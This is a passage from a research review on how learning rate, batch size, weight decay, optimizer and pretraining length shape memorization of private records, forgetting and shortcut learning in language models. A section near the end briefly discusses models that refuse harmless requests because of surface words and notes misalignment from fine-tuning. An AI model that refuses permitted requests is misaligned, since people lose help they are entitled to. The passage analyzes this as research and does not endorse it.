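The Pythia results also suggest that measuring memorization by recitation can count predictable text as memorized. By step 1,000, less than 1 percent of the way through training, the loss on the rare sequences had already dropped below that of the comparison groups. The model would not yet have seen most sequences that occur five times or fewer. Some of these "memorized" sequences were probably just easy to predict, perhaps because similar text is common. To separate memorization from predictability, researchers need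 to compare the model with one that did not see the text.

### Batch size and verbatim recall

In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) tested how batch size affects recitation when the total amount of text is fixed. They trained Llama-style models with a billion weights on 83 billion tokens, 2 percent of which came from public-domain books. The books included sets of 500 passages, with each set repeated a fixed number of times between 1 and 128. They prompted each finished model with the first 500 tokens of a passage and measured the share of the next 500 tokens that it reproduced in the right order. Unrelated passages score about 0.18 because common words recur in the same order by chance.

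The four batch sizes tested ranged from 0.5 million tokens (170,005 steps) to 2 million tokens (42,501 steps). Models trained with larger batches recited more of the training text. The gap between the smallest and largest batch reached 0.15, or about 75 of the 500 tokens, and was clearest for passages that had appeared more than 32 times.

The model trained with the largest batch recited more than the one trained with the smallest, even though it predicted ordinary text worse. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error on held-out text, was 22.86, compared with 18.71 for the smallest batch, so this is not a comparison at equal loss. If the largest-batch model recited more simply because it had trained further, we would expect its perplexity to be lower, not higher.

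A badly tuned learning rate is a more plausible problem. Xu and colleagues list one learning rate for the billion-weight model, whereas developers usually raise the rate along with the batch size. The large-batch models may have reproduced more training data only because their learning rate suited them poorly. The most informative comparison would be between the batches of 0.5 and 1 million tokens, because their perplexities were almost identical (18.71 and 18.75), but the 0.15 gap is between the smallest and largest batches. All the runs also used the same seed.

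Cumulative weight decay can explain only a small part of the difference. It shrinks earlier contributions to the weights at every step, and the smallest batch takes four times as many steps as the largest, but these models used a weight decay of only 0.01. Even if the learning rate had stayed at its peak of 0.0003, 60 percent of the first step's contribution would remain with the smallest batch and 88 percent with the largest. This gap would be smaller for passages scattered throughout the run.

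Batch size also matters much less than repetition. In the standard billion-weight model, going from 8 to 128 copies raised the score from 0.18 to 0.74. Larger models began substantial recitation with fewer copies, at around 16 for the model with 8 billion weights compared with around 64 for the billion-weight model.

Another of their experiments shows that recitation tests can miss what a model has learned. They moved the repeated passages 4,000 tokens deep into the context window, the stretch of text that a model processes at once, and put unrelated text in front. Recitation dropped to the level of unrelated passages, even after 128 copies. But the 8-billion-weight model's perplexity on those passages fell from 82 after one copy to below 4 after 128, so it had learned them very well.

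### Scoring memory of private records

Fine-tuning lacks the long stretch of fresh text that helps a model forget earlier examples in pretraining, and it often repeats the same records. How much a model memorizes also depends heavily on the kind of data. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) fine-tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model for one epoch on each of six datasets, with identical settings. The model memorized 0.015 percent of sequences from general web text and 4.6 percent of sequences from emails of the energy company Enron, a 300-fold difference.

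The most detailed evidence on settings comes from Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*. They fine-tuned models on three kinds of records:

- student essays containing names, phone numbers and similar details, which the publishers of the essays had replaced with invented ones
- synthetic files on job applicants
- published clinical cases, each with an invented patient identifier

For the applicants and the clinical cases, the memory test leaves out the document so that the model cannot read the answer from it. For instance, the model gets only the patient identifier and has to supply the diagnosis. For the essays, the test starts after any earlier mention of the detail being tested.

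Their main score uses the comparison that recitation tests lack. They split the records at random into two halves and train one model on each half with the same recipe. For a secret of $n$ tokens in one half, the score is the average difference in log-probability between the model that saw it and the model that did not:

$$\text{TRA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[\ln p_{\text{saw}}(x_t) - \ln p_{\text{did not see}}(x_t)\right]$$

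TRA stands for target reference advantage. Suppose the target model gives each digit of a phone number a probability of 0.8 and the reference model gives each digit 0.1. The score is then $\ln 8$, or about 2.1. Both models have learned what phone numbers look like, so that knowledge cancels out and the score reflects what is specific to the record.

An attacker would usually have only the released model. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore add three scores that need no second model: the probability of the secret, the same probability standardized against the model's other options at each token, and the secret's rank among up to 63 decoys of the same type. They measure how well each score separates secrets in the training data from secrets in held-out records. This separation score is 0 if the two groups are indistinguishable and 1 if they separate perfectly. In small samples, it can reach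 about 0.17 by chance for the essays and 0.26 for tests with 20 clinical cases.

### Training past the best validation loss

Developers commonly use early stopping, which means keeping the version of a model from the epoch where its loss on held-out examples is lowest. When Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained past that epoch, memorization usually kept rising until the model had trained for about ten times as many epochs, then leveled off.

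The cleanest comparison covers 35 combinations of task difficulty and dataset size, using a 160-million-parameter Pythia model and two seeds. When validation loss was lowest, secrets from the training data were on average 2.6 times as probable as unseen ones, rising to 112 times after longer training. The ratio rose in 32 of the 35 combinations.

Early stopping works less well when the secrets make up a small part of the text. With the applicant files, the model had to produce only the secret, and memorization stayed flat until the best epoch. With the essays, memorization rose from the start. The validation loss for the essays depends almost entirely on ordinary sentences, so it keeps improving for several epochs while the model also memorizes the phone numbers.

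In two runs of a billion-parameter model on the essays, the validation losses after the first and second epochs differed by less than 0.02, but leakage differed by about a factor of two. A developer choosing between the two versions by validation loss could easily pick the one that leaks about twice as much.

Rare records can be at the greatest risk of memorization. In another experiment, 20 of 2,000 training examples asked for an applicant's favorite number, which was random and appeared nowhere in the file. When the model trained on those 20 examples alone, validation loss was lowest after one epoch. When they were mixed with the other 1,980, validation loss kept improving for about ten epochs, and each epoch gave the model another chance to learn the 20 numbers. The ratio between the probabilities that the two half-data models gave the secret numbers was 66 times higher with the mixed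 data than with the 20 examples alone for the 70-million-weight model, and 15 times higher for the 160-million-weight model. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, since three seeds of the smaller model gave ratios of 99, 2,459 and 8,671.

### Learning rate

For the learning-rate sweep, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 70 million to a billion weights at rates from 0.00001 to 0.0005, stopping each run at its lowest validation loss. Memorization rose with the learning rate in 14 of 15 series, each with a fixed model and dataset size. Most series had two or three seeds. The separation score, measured by the probability of the secret, rose from near chance to about 0.5 on the essays and from about 0.3 to 0.8 on the clinical cases.

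More passes over the data do not explain the greater memorization at higher learning rates. On the essays, the 70-million-parameter model memorized least at the lowest rate, even though it trained for nine or ten epochs at that rate and only three to five at the higher ones. In a separate experiment with a single seed, a low-rate run stayed near chance on a rare set of clinical cases through 129 epochs. The standard run took 24 epochs, and by the end the model trained on those cases assigned the diagnoses more than 4,000 times the probability that its counterpart did.

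Larger steps could still amount to more training, so the researchers also compared models at matched loss. They fine-tuned on 200 clinical cases at several learning rates, with three seeds each, and scored the models from the first step onward. At every level of fit and for every seed, models trained at the lowest rate leaked less than those trained at higher rates, as measured by the probability of the secret. The separation scores at the lowest and highest rates still differed by 0.3 to 0.4 after training loss had fallen almost to zero in all runs.

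That gap is too large for chance, but its size depends on the score. Measured by TRA, it was about 0.1 for the 160-million-parameter model and half that for the 70-million-parameter model. The scores probably differ because a high learning rate makes a model more confident about everything it trained on. TRA cancels out this general confidence because its comparison model was trained at the same rate. An attacker who sees only the released model can still exploit that confidence, so the larger gap is more relevant to privacy. The smaller gap, measured by TRA, better estimates how much more the model stores about each record.

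The essays gave a similar result. At equal training loss, the run at the lowest rate leaked least under every score. This result is less certain because the lowest and highest rates had only one seed each, and the lowest-rate run did not get far enough to be compared over the whole range.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say they do not know why a lower learning rate produces less memorization at the same fit. They guess that a large step stores more of an example's details before updates from other examples can erase them. In an experiment consistent with this guess, they trained on one clinical case per optimizer step instead of 16. A single pass produced as much memorization as 70 epochs of ordinary training at the same learning rate. This did not happen with the essays, perhaps because the few private tokens in a long document have little influence on the step.

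The clinical result is the opposite of what the pretraining experiment found, where smaller batches led to less recitation. Both experiments kept the learning rate fixed while changing the batch size, but they differed in many other ways. In pretraining, the model saw the books dozens of times, with billions of tokens of other text following each exposure, whereas the entire clinical dataset was tiny. Neither a general rule that small batches protect privacy nor one that they endanger it is consistent with both results.

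The learning rate can also distort comparisons between model sizes. When all sizes trained at the same learning rate, the billion-parameter model memorized more of the essays than the smaller models did. When it trained at a tenth of the smaller models' rate, it memorized less than the 70-million-parameter model. Larger models are often trained at lower rates, so a researcher who followed this practice might conclude that larger models are safer.

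### Early stopping, regularizers and differential privacy

Early stopping prevented much of the memorization that longer training would have added, but in most cases a measurable amount remained. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore tested what other methods add to early stopping, including differential privacy and regularizers such as weight decay and dropout, which developers use against overfitting. Differential privacy limits each example's influence on a training step and adds random noise, so that the finished model depends only slightly on any one record. A smaller privacy budget, written $\varepsilon$, means stronger protection.

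The table gives results for a billion-parameter Pythia model fine-tuned on 20 clinical cases, averaged over three seeds. The separation score is the highest of the four, and the loss is measured on held-out cases. Without any of these methods, the loss was 2.28.

| Method | Separation score | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay 0.1 | 0.90 | 2.28 |
| Weight decay 0.3 | 0.88 | 2.29 |
| Gradient clipping, limit 0.1 | 0.88 | 2.29 |
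| Dropout 10 percent | 0.84 | 2.07 |
| Dropout 30 percent | 0.84 | 2.22 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.24 | 3.11 |
| Differential privacy, $\varepsilon$ = 16 | 0.18 | 3.93 |
| TRAP, penalty weight 2 | 0.38 | 2.64 |
| TRAP, penalty weight 4 | 0.24 | 2.92 |

The weight-decay result is consistent with the formula for cumulative decay. With 20 cases, a batch size of 16 and at most 15 epochs, a run has at most about 30 steps. At a learning rate of 0.00005 and a weight decay of 0.3, the first step's contribution to the weights shrinks by less than 0.05 percent over the whole run. Weight decay needs tens of thousands of steps to erase much, far more than a small fine-tuning run has.

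The same calculation casts doubt on one result that seems to favor weight decay. For the billion-weight model on the essays, the separation score was 0.63 with a weight decay of 0.01 and 0.37 with 0.1, at the same held-out loss. But these runs used a learning rate of 0.00001 and reached their best epoch after roughly 400 or 800 steps, so a weight decay of 0.1 would have removed less than 0.1 percent of any contribution. This model's first two epochs nearly tied on validation loss but differed twofold in leakage, so a tiny change that switched which epoch was selected would be enough to produce the whole drop.

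Dropout improved the model without making it much more private. A rate of 10 percent lowered the held-out loss from 2.28 to 2.07, but the separation score was still 0.84. With the rare favorite numbers, dropout again lowered the loss, and the separation scores were 1.00 and 0.96 for the two model sizes. These results come from fine-tuning Pythia models, whose design dates from 2023. They don't show how dropout would affect memorization when pretraining a current model, where developers mostly don't use it.

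Differential privacy reduced the clinical separation score to chance, but it also removed most of the improvement from fine-tuning. On the essays, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the 70-million-parameter model's loss from 3.9 to about 3.5. Fine-tuning with differential privacy at $\varepsilon$ = 8 lowered it only to 3.73, which is less than half the improvement. The separation score was 0.17 with differential privacy and 0.71 without it.

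LoRA, an ordinary design choice, sometimes reduced memorization much more effectively. On the essays, rank 64 lowered the 70-million-weight model's separation score to 0.21 and improved its held-out loss to 3.36. On the favorite numbers, the 160-million-weight model's score fell from 0.51 at rank 64 to 0.17 at rank 1, and its loss stayed below that of full fine-tuning. A smaller update to the weights has less room to store individual records. On the clinical cases, however, LoRA reached a low score only with a much higher loss, so developers would have to test it on their own data.

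Ustaomeroglu and colleagues propose TRAP, which penalizes a model for giving a token much more probability than a model trained on the other half of the data does. In their tests, including one with Llama 3.1 8B, TRAP offered a better trade-off than the regularizers and differential privacy. With Llama, a weight decay of 0.3 left the separation score at 0.56 with a loss of 1.62, while TRAP lowered the score to 0.30 with a loss of 1.71. The Llama results come from single runs on 20 cases, where a score of 0.26 can arise by chance. TRAP gives no formal guarantee, and the researchers have not tested it against an attacker who adapts to it.

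## Same training loss, different behavior on other tasks

Models fine-tuned on clinical records at different learning rates leaked different amounts of that data even when they fit the records equally well. Models with equal training loss can also differ in ability. Training loss measures only how well a model predicts the training examples, and a large network can fit those examples in many ways that lead to different answers on other inputs.

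### Many ways to fit the same data

Even with only two weights, models with the same training loss can behave differently on new inputs. Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, both weights start at zero, and every training example has $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and the correct answer 1. Any weights with $w_1 + 3w_2 = 1$ fit the data perfectly. Plain gradient descent moves $w_2$ three times as far as $w_1$, because the gradient for $w_2$ is three times as large, and ends at $w_1 = 0.1$ and $w_2 = 0.3$. Adam, which is AdamW without the weight decay, divides each gradient by its recent size, so it moves both weights equally and both end at 0.25. Both trained models have zero training loss, but on a new example with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the first predicts 0.1 and the second predicts 0.25.

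In this model, the learning rate affects only how fast gradient descent reaches the solution. A neural network's loss has many separate low regions because the network multiplies weights from different layers together, and the learning rate can affect which region a run ends in.

Weight decay can move a model from one solution to another long after it has fitted the training data. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues described small networks trained on tables of arithmetic results. The networks soon got nearly all the training examples right, but did badly on held-out examples for a very long time before learning to answer those too. The researchers called this delayed generalization "grokking" and found that weight decay was one of the most effective ways to encourage it. A common explanation is that memorizing the table takes larger weights than computing the answers by a rule, so weight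 decay favors the rule because it shrinks weights toward zero.

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for cases where many different models fit the same data about equally well. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues introduced the term "underspecification" for training procedures that can return many models with equally good held-out performance.

### The optimizer's part in the outcome

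*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have judged optimizers too much by speed. That habit comes from convex problems, where the loss has a single lowest region and a better optimizer only reaches it sooner. In a neural network, two optimizers can end in different minima, and the resulting models may differ in how much they forget or how they represent their inputs. The paper urges researchers to study these differences and design optimizers that produce particular properties.

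Its first example concerns catastrophic forgetting. A small network learned three tasks in turn, each with handwritten digits to recognize whose pixels had been scrambled in a different way. The researchers compared three optimizers, AdamW, Shampoo and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which simply steps along the gradient of each batch. Unlike AdamW, Shampoo estimates how changing one weight alters the gradients of others. They tuned each optimizer separately and stopped training on each task at the best test error. Shampoo gave the best final average accuracy over the three tasks because the network had forgotten less of the earlier ones.

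In a second experiment, a network learned the digits two at a time. Its accuracy on earlier pairs fell much more sharply with Adam than with Shampoo, and lowering Adam's learning rate did not help. Pascanu and colleagues think that AdamW and SGD overshoot and then correct, and that this wasted movement spreads what the network has learned over more dimensions, where later training can disturb it. They describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a tested method.

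Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, compared the minima more directly. They trained four small networks on handwritten digits, from 75 random starts each with SGD and with a method that also uses the curvature of the loss. The loss barriers between SGD solutions were lower than those between the other method's solutions, even when the researchers stopped every run at its best test loss. The SGD runs used batches of 64 images and the others used the whole training set at every step, so the batch size may account for part of the difference.

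In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) measured hidden differences between networks trained to forecast how much large American companies' share prices would fluctuate the next day. They combined four network designs with three optimizers (SGD, Adam and Muon), tuned each combination separately, and trained it with 13 random seeds. Of the 66 pairs of combinations, 59 showed no significant difference in test error.

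To rule out chance, the researchers then retrained every combination from three shared sets of starting weights, with the data in the same order. In 11 of 12 comparisons between optimizers, predictions from models trained with different optimizers were 1.3 to 7.8 times as far apart as predictions from repeated runs with either optimizer. The predictions differed by 5 to 17 percent of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of the models' errors differed by less than 0.7 percent of it. Portfolios built from the forecasts earned similar risk-adjusted returns but differed by up to 58 percent in how much trading they required.

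The one exception was the comparison of Adam with Muon in a transformer, the network design behind current language models. Language model developers now face the same choice of optimizer. Share prices are so noisy that many different functions predict them about equally badly, so predicting them may leave more room for hidden differences than modeling language does.

### Fine-tuning at different learning rates

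The best evidence for language models comes from Rofin, Varre and Flammarion's *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026). They fine-tuned four pretrained models with about a billion weights each (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3), each at a range of learning rates. Their main dataset consisted of only the preferred responses from Anthropic's collection of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness.

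The learning rate stayed constant after 20 warmup steps, and the runs used no weight decay, so neither learning-rate decay nor faster weight shrinkage could explain differences at equal loss. Training ended when the loss on held-out conversations stopped improving or after 30,000 steps, whichever came first.

During fine-tuning, the researchers tested the four models on six multiple-choice benchmarks covering science, common sense and reading, and averaged the accuracies. All four models lost some of this general ability. At the same training loss, the models trained at higher learning rates had lost more, so a long run at a low rate is not equivalent to a short run at a high rate.

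Formatting may explain part of the drop from the base model, since the fine-tuned models were tested on the benchmark questions in a chat format and the base models were not. It cannot explain the differences between learning rates, because all the fine-tuned models were tested in the same format. Rofin and colleagues do not report repeated seeds for these runs, but chance is unlikely to have produced the same ordering in four models.

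The pattern is less clear in a second dataset, Tülu 3, which contains general instructions. The models forgot quickly at the start of training and then stayed about level as the training loss fell, so there was little of the curve left to compare.

### Measuring how far a model has drifted

To find out what the learning rate had changed inside the models, Rofin and colleagues compared their activations, the numbers that a network computes at each layer as it processes text. They ran the same text through the base model and the fine-tuned model. For each, they found the $k$ directions along which the activations at a given layer vary most, and wrote them as the rows of two matrices, $Q_{\text{base}}$ and $Q_{\text{FT}}$. The mean principal angle between the two sets of directions is

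$$\text{MPA} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\arccos\,\sigma_i\!\left(Q_{\text{base}}Q_{\text{FT}}^{\top}\right)$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th singular value of the product. With $k = 1$, this is just the angle between two directions. If their product is 0.9, the angle is 0.45 radians, or about 26 degrees. The measure is zero for identical models and grows as the fine-tuned model's activations turn away from those of the base model.

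At equal training loss, the angle used to measure drift was larger in models trained at higher learning rates. To check this measure in Gemma 3, the researchers also measured drift with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into more interpretable features. The two measures agreed almost perfectly.

Most of the difference in drift between learning rates arose early in fine-tuning, while the losses were still similar. The researchers therefore measured the loss and the angle at several points along each of the first 100 steps. Within a step, the angle grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. The loss fell quickly at first and then more slowly, because the gradient is accurate only near the point where the optimizer computed it.

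Suppose a step of size $s$ adds $s$ units of drift and lowers the loss by $s - s^2/2$ units, and a run has to lower the loss by 9 units in total.

- With $s = 1$, each step lowers the loss by 0.5. The run needs 18 steps and accumulates 18 units of drift.
- With $s = 0.2$, each step lowers the loss by 0.18. The run needs 50 steps but accumulates only 10 units of drift.

Training with the smaller steps takes almost three times as long and moves the model only a little more than half as far. The example assumes that every step has the same trade-off and that the drift from successive steps adds up, which is only roughly true in a real network. Rofin and colleagues did not vary drift independently of the learning rate, so they have shown that drift and forgetting are correlated, but not that drift causes forgetting.

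### A toy network that forgets

The same behavior appeared in a network simple enough to inspect weight by weight. It has 100 input features, and the strength of each is the product of two weights, $u_i v_i$. At the start of fine-tuning, the network uses features 23 to 66, which represent what it learned in pretraining. The fine-tuning task needs features 0 to 45. Features 46 to 66 are therefore old knowledge that the new task neither needs nor contradicts.

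The fine-tuning data contains fewer examples than there are features, so many settings of the weights fit it perfectly. With SGD, both small and large steps brought the training loss close to zero. The network kept much of its old knowledge after training with small steps but lost a substantial part of it with large steps, even though fitting the data did not require forgetting. Rofin and colleagues cite earlier theory of such networks, according to which large steps cause this forgetting by weakening the influence of the starting weights.

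Forgetting also depends on where training starts. At the same learning rate, the toy network forgot more when it spent more time in regions of high sharpness, where a small change in the weights raises the loss steeply. Lowering the learning rate late in pretraining may leave a language model in such a region.

### Whether less forgetting means less learning

Rofin and colleagues matched their models on training loss, but not on performance on new conversations. They recommend the lowest learning rate that doesn't hurt performance on the fine-tuning task, but their experiment doesn't establish how much a low rate hurts that performance. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, measured performance on new examples of the task. They pretrained two copies of GPT-2 small, one with AdamW and one with Muon, and fine-tuned both on mathematics, general instructions and code.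 For every method, they tried a range of learning rates and saved models throughout training. They compared each model's loss on new examples of the task with its loss on general web text, a measure of forgetting.

Fine-tuning with the same optimizer as in pretraining consistently gave the best combinations of learning new tasks and retaining earlier abilities. SGD could also learn the new tasks reasonably well, but it caused much more forgetting for the same gain. Llama-2-7B, which was pretrained with AdamW, showed the same advantage for AdamW when fine-tuned on mathematics problems.

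The results also complicate LoRA's reputation for causing less forgetting than full fine-tuning. In the GPT-2 experiments, for every LoRA model there was a fully fine-tuned one that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. An earlier comparison favored LoRA on forgetting, but it tested each method only at the learning rate where it learned best. Full fine-tuning at a lower rate learns less but also forgets less, and LoRA's advantage disappeared once Liu and colleagues accounted for this.

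Their explanation starts from the fact that pretraining ends near a minimum, where small changes in the weights have almost no first-order effect on the loss. For a weight matrix that changes by $\Delta W$, they approximate the increase in pretraining loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta W x\rVert^2$$

where $x$ is the layer's input when the model reads pretraining text. A large change does little harm if it acts on inputs that rarely occur. AdamW and Muon leave different patterns in these inputs (they are sparser after AdamW), and each optimizer's updates suit the pattern that it produced. The proof rests on strong simplifying assumptions. Still, it gives a practical reason to check how an open model was pretrained, because a developer who fine-tunes a Muon-trained model with AdamW out of habit may cause avoidable forgetting.

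### Shifted versions of the training task

Researchers use "out-of-distribution" to mean two different things. Rofin and colleagues mean tasks unrelated to the fine-tuning data, such as science questions for a model trained on conversations. Others mean the training task under changed conditions, such as recognizing cows on a beach after training on photographs of cows in fields. A classifier trained on those photographs may have learned to recognize the grass, a spurious feature that predicts the right answer in training but not in later use.

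Higher learning rates tend to help on this second kind of test. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained image classifiers on data with built-in shortcuts. In one dataset, the color of a handwritten digit indicated its label in 97.5 percent of the training images but was uninformative in the test. They trained most models until they classified every training image correctly, usually with at least three seeds. Accuracy on the test without the shortcut rose with the learning rate across several datasets and network designs.

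The researchers also varied other settings. The table gives the lowest and highest test accuracy, in percent, of an 18-layer image classifier as each setting varied. In the second dataset, the shortcut is a digit next to a photograph, and in the third, it is a bright digit next to a dim one.

| Setting varied | Colored digits | Digit and photograph | Two digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 72–92 | 24–47 | 88–96 |
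| Batch size | 68–90 | 26–46 | 85–97 |
| Momentum | 68–91 | 26–46 | 86–96 |
| Weight decay | 72–90 | 24–47 | 87–97 |

Momentum is the share of earlier steps that carries over into the next one. All four settings changed test accuracy by similar amounts, so the learning rate mattered no more than the others. But test accuracy differed by about 20 points among models with perfect training accuracy, far more than it usually varies between seeds. Models with perfect training accuracy can still differ in training loss, so the researchers also continued some runs until the loss was below 0.00001, and test accuracy hardly changed.

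They attribute the effect to the few training images that contradict the shortcut. High learning rates quickly make a network more confident, including on the images it gets wrong. For example, if a network using only color favors its chosen label by a margin of 2 in log-odds, its loss is 0.13 on an image where color gives the right label and 2.13 on one where it doesn't. If 2.5 percent of the images contradict the shortcut, they contribute 30 percent of the total loss. At a margin of 6, they contribute 98 percent, so training pushes the weights almost entirely toward no longer relying on color. At a low learning rate, the network can keep the shortcut and memorize the exceptions.

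Barsbey and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained image transformer to classify photographs of celebrities. Its accuracy on the group of images it classified least accurately ranged from 41 to 48 percent, and was again better at higher learning rates. A high learning rate may therefore help a pretrained model handle shifted data in its new task while weakening the abilities it had before fine-tuning. However, none of these experiments measured both effects in the same model.

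### Which optimizer resists shortcuts

In the two-weight example, gradient descent relied mainly on the stronger feature, while Adam spread the prediction more evenly. Something similar seems to happen in larger networks. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to tell the digit 0 from the digits 1 and 2. A colored patch in the corner of each image also gave the answer. When they swapped the colors in the test, the SGD-trained network was right 67 percent of the time and the Adam-trained network 86 percent.

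Their best-controlled comparison used artificial yes-or-no data, with both models at a comparable training loss. Accuracy was 89.6 percent with SGD and 97.9 percent with Adam. The researchers then retrained only the last layer to see which features the rest of the network had encoded. The correlation with the complex but reliable feature was 0.51 for SGD and 0.87 for Adam, while the correlation with the shortcut was 0.78 for SGD and 0.36 for Adam. Adam also did better on the worst-performing groups in two text datasets. In one of them, the task is to judge whether an online comment is toxic, and mentions of race, religion or gender are a misleading clue.

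Adam's advantage depends on the shortcut being the stronger feature. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) marked handwritten digits with a single pixel whose position depended on the digit's class. When the pixel was faint, networks trained with SGD reached higher accuracy on unmarked digits than those trained with Muon. As the pixel grew brighter, Muon overtook SGD. Muon learns all features at about the same speed, whereas SGD learns strong features first. This helps SGD when the digit is the stronger feature but hurts it when the pixel is.

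Learning everything at once can also keep a network from finding what different cases have in common. In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues trained a network to translate from seven input formats to seven output formats, but showed it only 14 of the 49 combinations. Both SGD and a simplified version of Muon fitted these 14 perfectly. The network trained with SGD also handled the combinations it had never seen, while the one trained with Muon had in effect memorized each pair separately.

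Developers rarely train large language models with SGD, so comparing AdamW with Muon is more useful. Liu and colleagues trained language models on a mixture of normal text and text with its words in random order, which a model can only memorize. Given 128 tokens, the Muon model reproduced the next eight exactly in 12.2 percent of the scrambled sequences, compared with 7.0 percent for the AdamW model. On normal text, the Muon model did worse, at 44.8 percent compared with 49.8. The Muon model also had the lower training loss, 1.14 against 1.44, so it may have memorized more scrambled text because it had trained further, though that would not explain its worse result on normal text.

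### From general ability to refusals

Apart from the toxic-comment test, these experiments measured capabilities or performance on toy tasks, and none measured refusals. The drift argument applies regardless of what a feature does, so it implies that a low learning rate will also preserve refusals when a developer fine-tunes a model on unrelated data. Fine-tuning studies have tested this directly.

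The work on shortcuts raises a different concern, about how models first learn to refuse. If most harmful requests in the training data contain words such as "bomb", a model can fit the data by reacting to those words instead of the intent. It would then refuse harmless questions about bombs and answer harmful ones in unusual wording. If language models behave like the image classifiers, a higher learning rate might reduce this problem, and the learning rate that best protects old refusals would not be the best one for teaching new ones. This is speculation until someone compares models safety-trained at different learning rates, at equal loss, on reworded requests.

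Zhang and colleagues found that training loss mostly determined how misaligned their model became. A setting that changes how much general knowledge a model keeps at a given loss may therefore have little effect on how harmful it becomes. Zhang and colleagues varied the learning rate schedule, while Rofin and colleagues varied a constant learning rate on a model about 30 times smaller, so the two findings do not contradict each other.

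## Pretraining settings whose effects appear only after fine-tuning

A base model's pretraining settings partly determine how much it forgets during fine-tuning and how readily it picks up new behavior. Developers usually choose those settings to get a low pretraining loss, which measures neither. Several studies have changed one pretraining setting at a time and followed the models through fine-tuning. Only one of them, on weight decay, included safety training.

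### Weight decay above the default

Han and colleagues pretrained five groups of models, varying the weight decay within each group. They then fine-tuned the models on the same tasks and tested how well each model had learned them. They call this ability plasticity. The table shows which tested weight decay gave the lowest pretraining loss and which gave the best average results after fine-tuning on six reasoning datasets.

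| Model | Training tokens per weight | Best for pretraining loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 0.5B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 1B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 4B | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The best value after fine-tuning was above the default of 0.1 in every group. The 4-billion-parameter group provides the weakest evidence because it included only three values (0, 0.1 and 1.0).

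The last row is closest to current practice. At 140 tokens per weight, a weight decay of 0.1 gave a pretraining loss of 2.609 and 0.3 gave 2.621, so a developer choosing by loss would have picked the model that learned less from fine-tuning. Even a weight decay of 1.0, which raised the loss to 2.706 and lowered accuracy on general benchmarks from 61 to 56 percent, gave better results on the reasoning tasks after fine-tuning than 0.1 did. But the weight decay that gave the best results after fine-tuning dropped from 1.0 to 0.3 as the amount of pretraining text grew. Olmo 3 7B trained on about 850 tokens per weight, and with that much text the best value could be near the default again.

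Han and colleagues ran pretraining only once for each weight decay value, but they repeated the comparison at three pretraining learning rates, with new base models each time. Models with higher weight decay did better at all three rates, and also across 27 combinations of fine-tuning settings. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the result in the 1-billion-weight OLMo models trained on 20 tokens per weight, the models used in these checks. At 140 tokens per weight, the model with a weight decay of 0.1 came from an earlier study, so it may differ from the others in more than its weight decay.

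It is less clear why weight decay helps. Models pretrained with more weight decay overfitted their pretraining data less, and a simple classifier could predict a text's topic or sentiment more accurately from their activations. Han and colleagues describe these as correlations that might explain the effect.

### The safety test

For the safety test, Han and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 20,000 general instructions mixed with 300, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 safety examples, so safety examples made up between 1.5 and 9 percent of the mixture. Each model then responded to 100 harmful prompts, and a scoring model rated the harmfulness of every response from 0 to 4.

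They report that models pretrained with a weight decay above 0.1 did better on this test, as they had on the other tasks. They chart each model's scores but do not state the size of the improvement. A small improvement would be hard to establish with 100 prompts. If scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two models has a standard error of 0.14 points, without counting variation between training runs. The test also had no harmless requests, so a model that refused more requests of every kind would have looked safer.

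This is still the most direct evidence that an ordinary pretraining setting can affect how well safety training works. The experiment stopped after one round of fine-tuning, so it does not show how long the effect lasts.

### Longer pretraining

Pretraining length is also a setting, and developers generally assume that more text makes a better model. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, using saved versions of OLMo-1B. They fine-tuned each version on conversations, chose the best learning rate for each, and averaged the results over three runs.

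Springer and colleagues use the term "catastrophic overtraining" for a case in which the base model kept improving up to 3 trillion pretraining tokens, but the fine-tuned model didn't. After fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 percent lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and 2 percent lower on ARC, a set of science questions, than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Overall, it performed about as well as the version pretrained on 1.5 trillion.

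The problem did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That model saw about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so it may not have trained long enough. Larger models may also be less prone to the problem.

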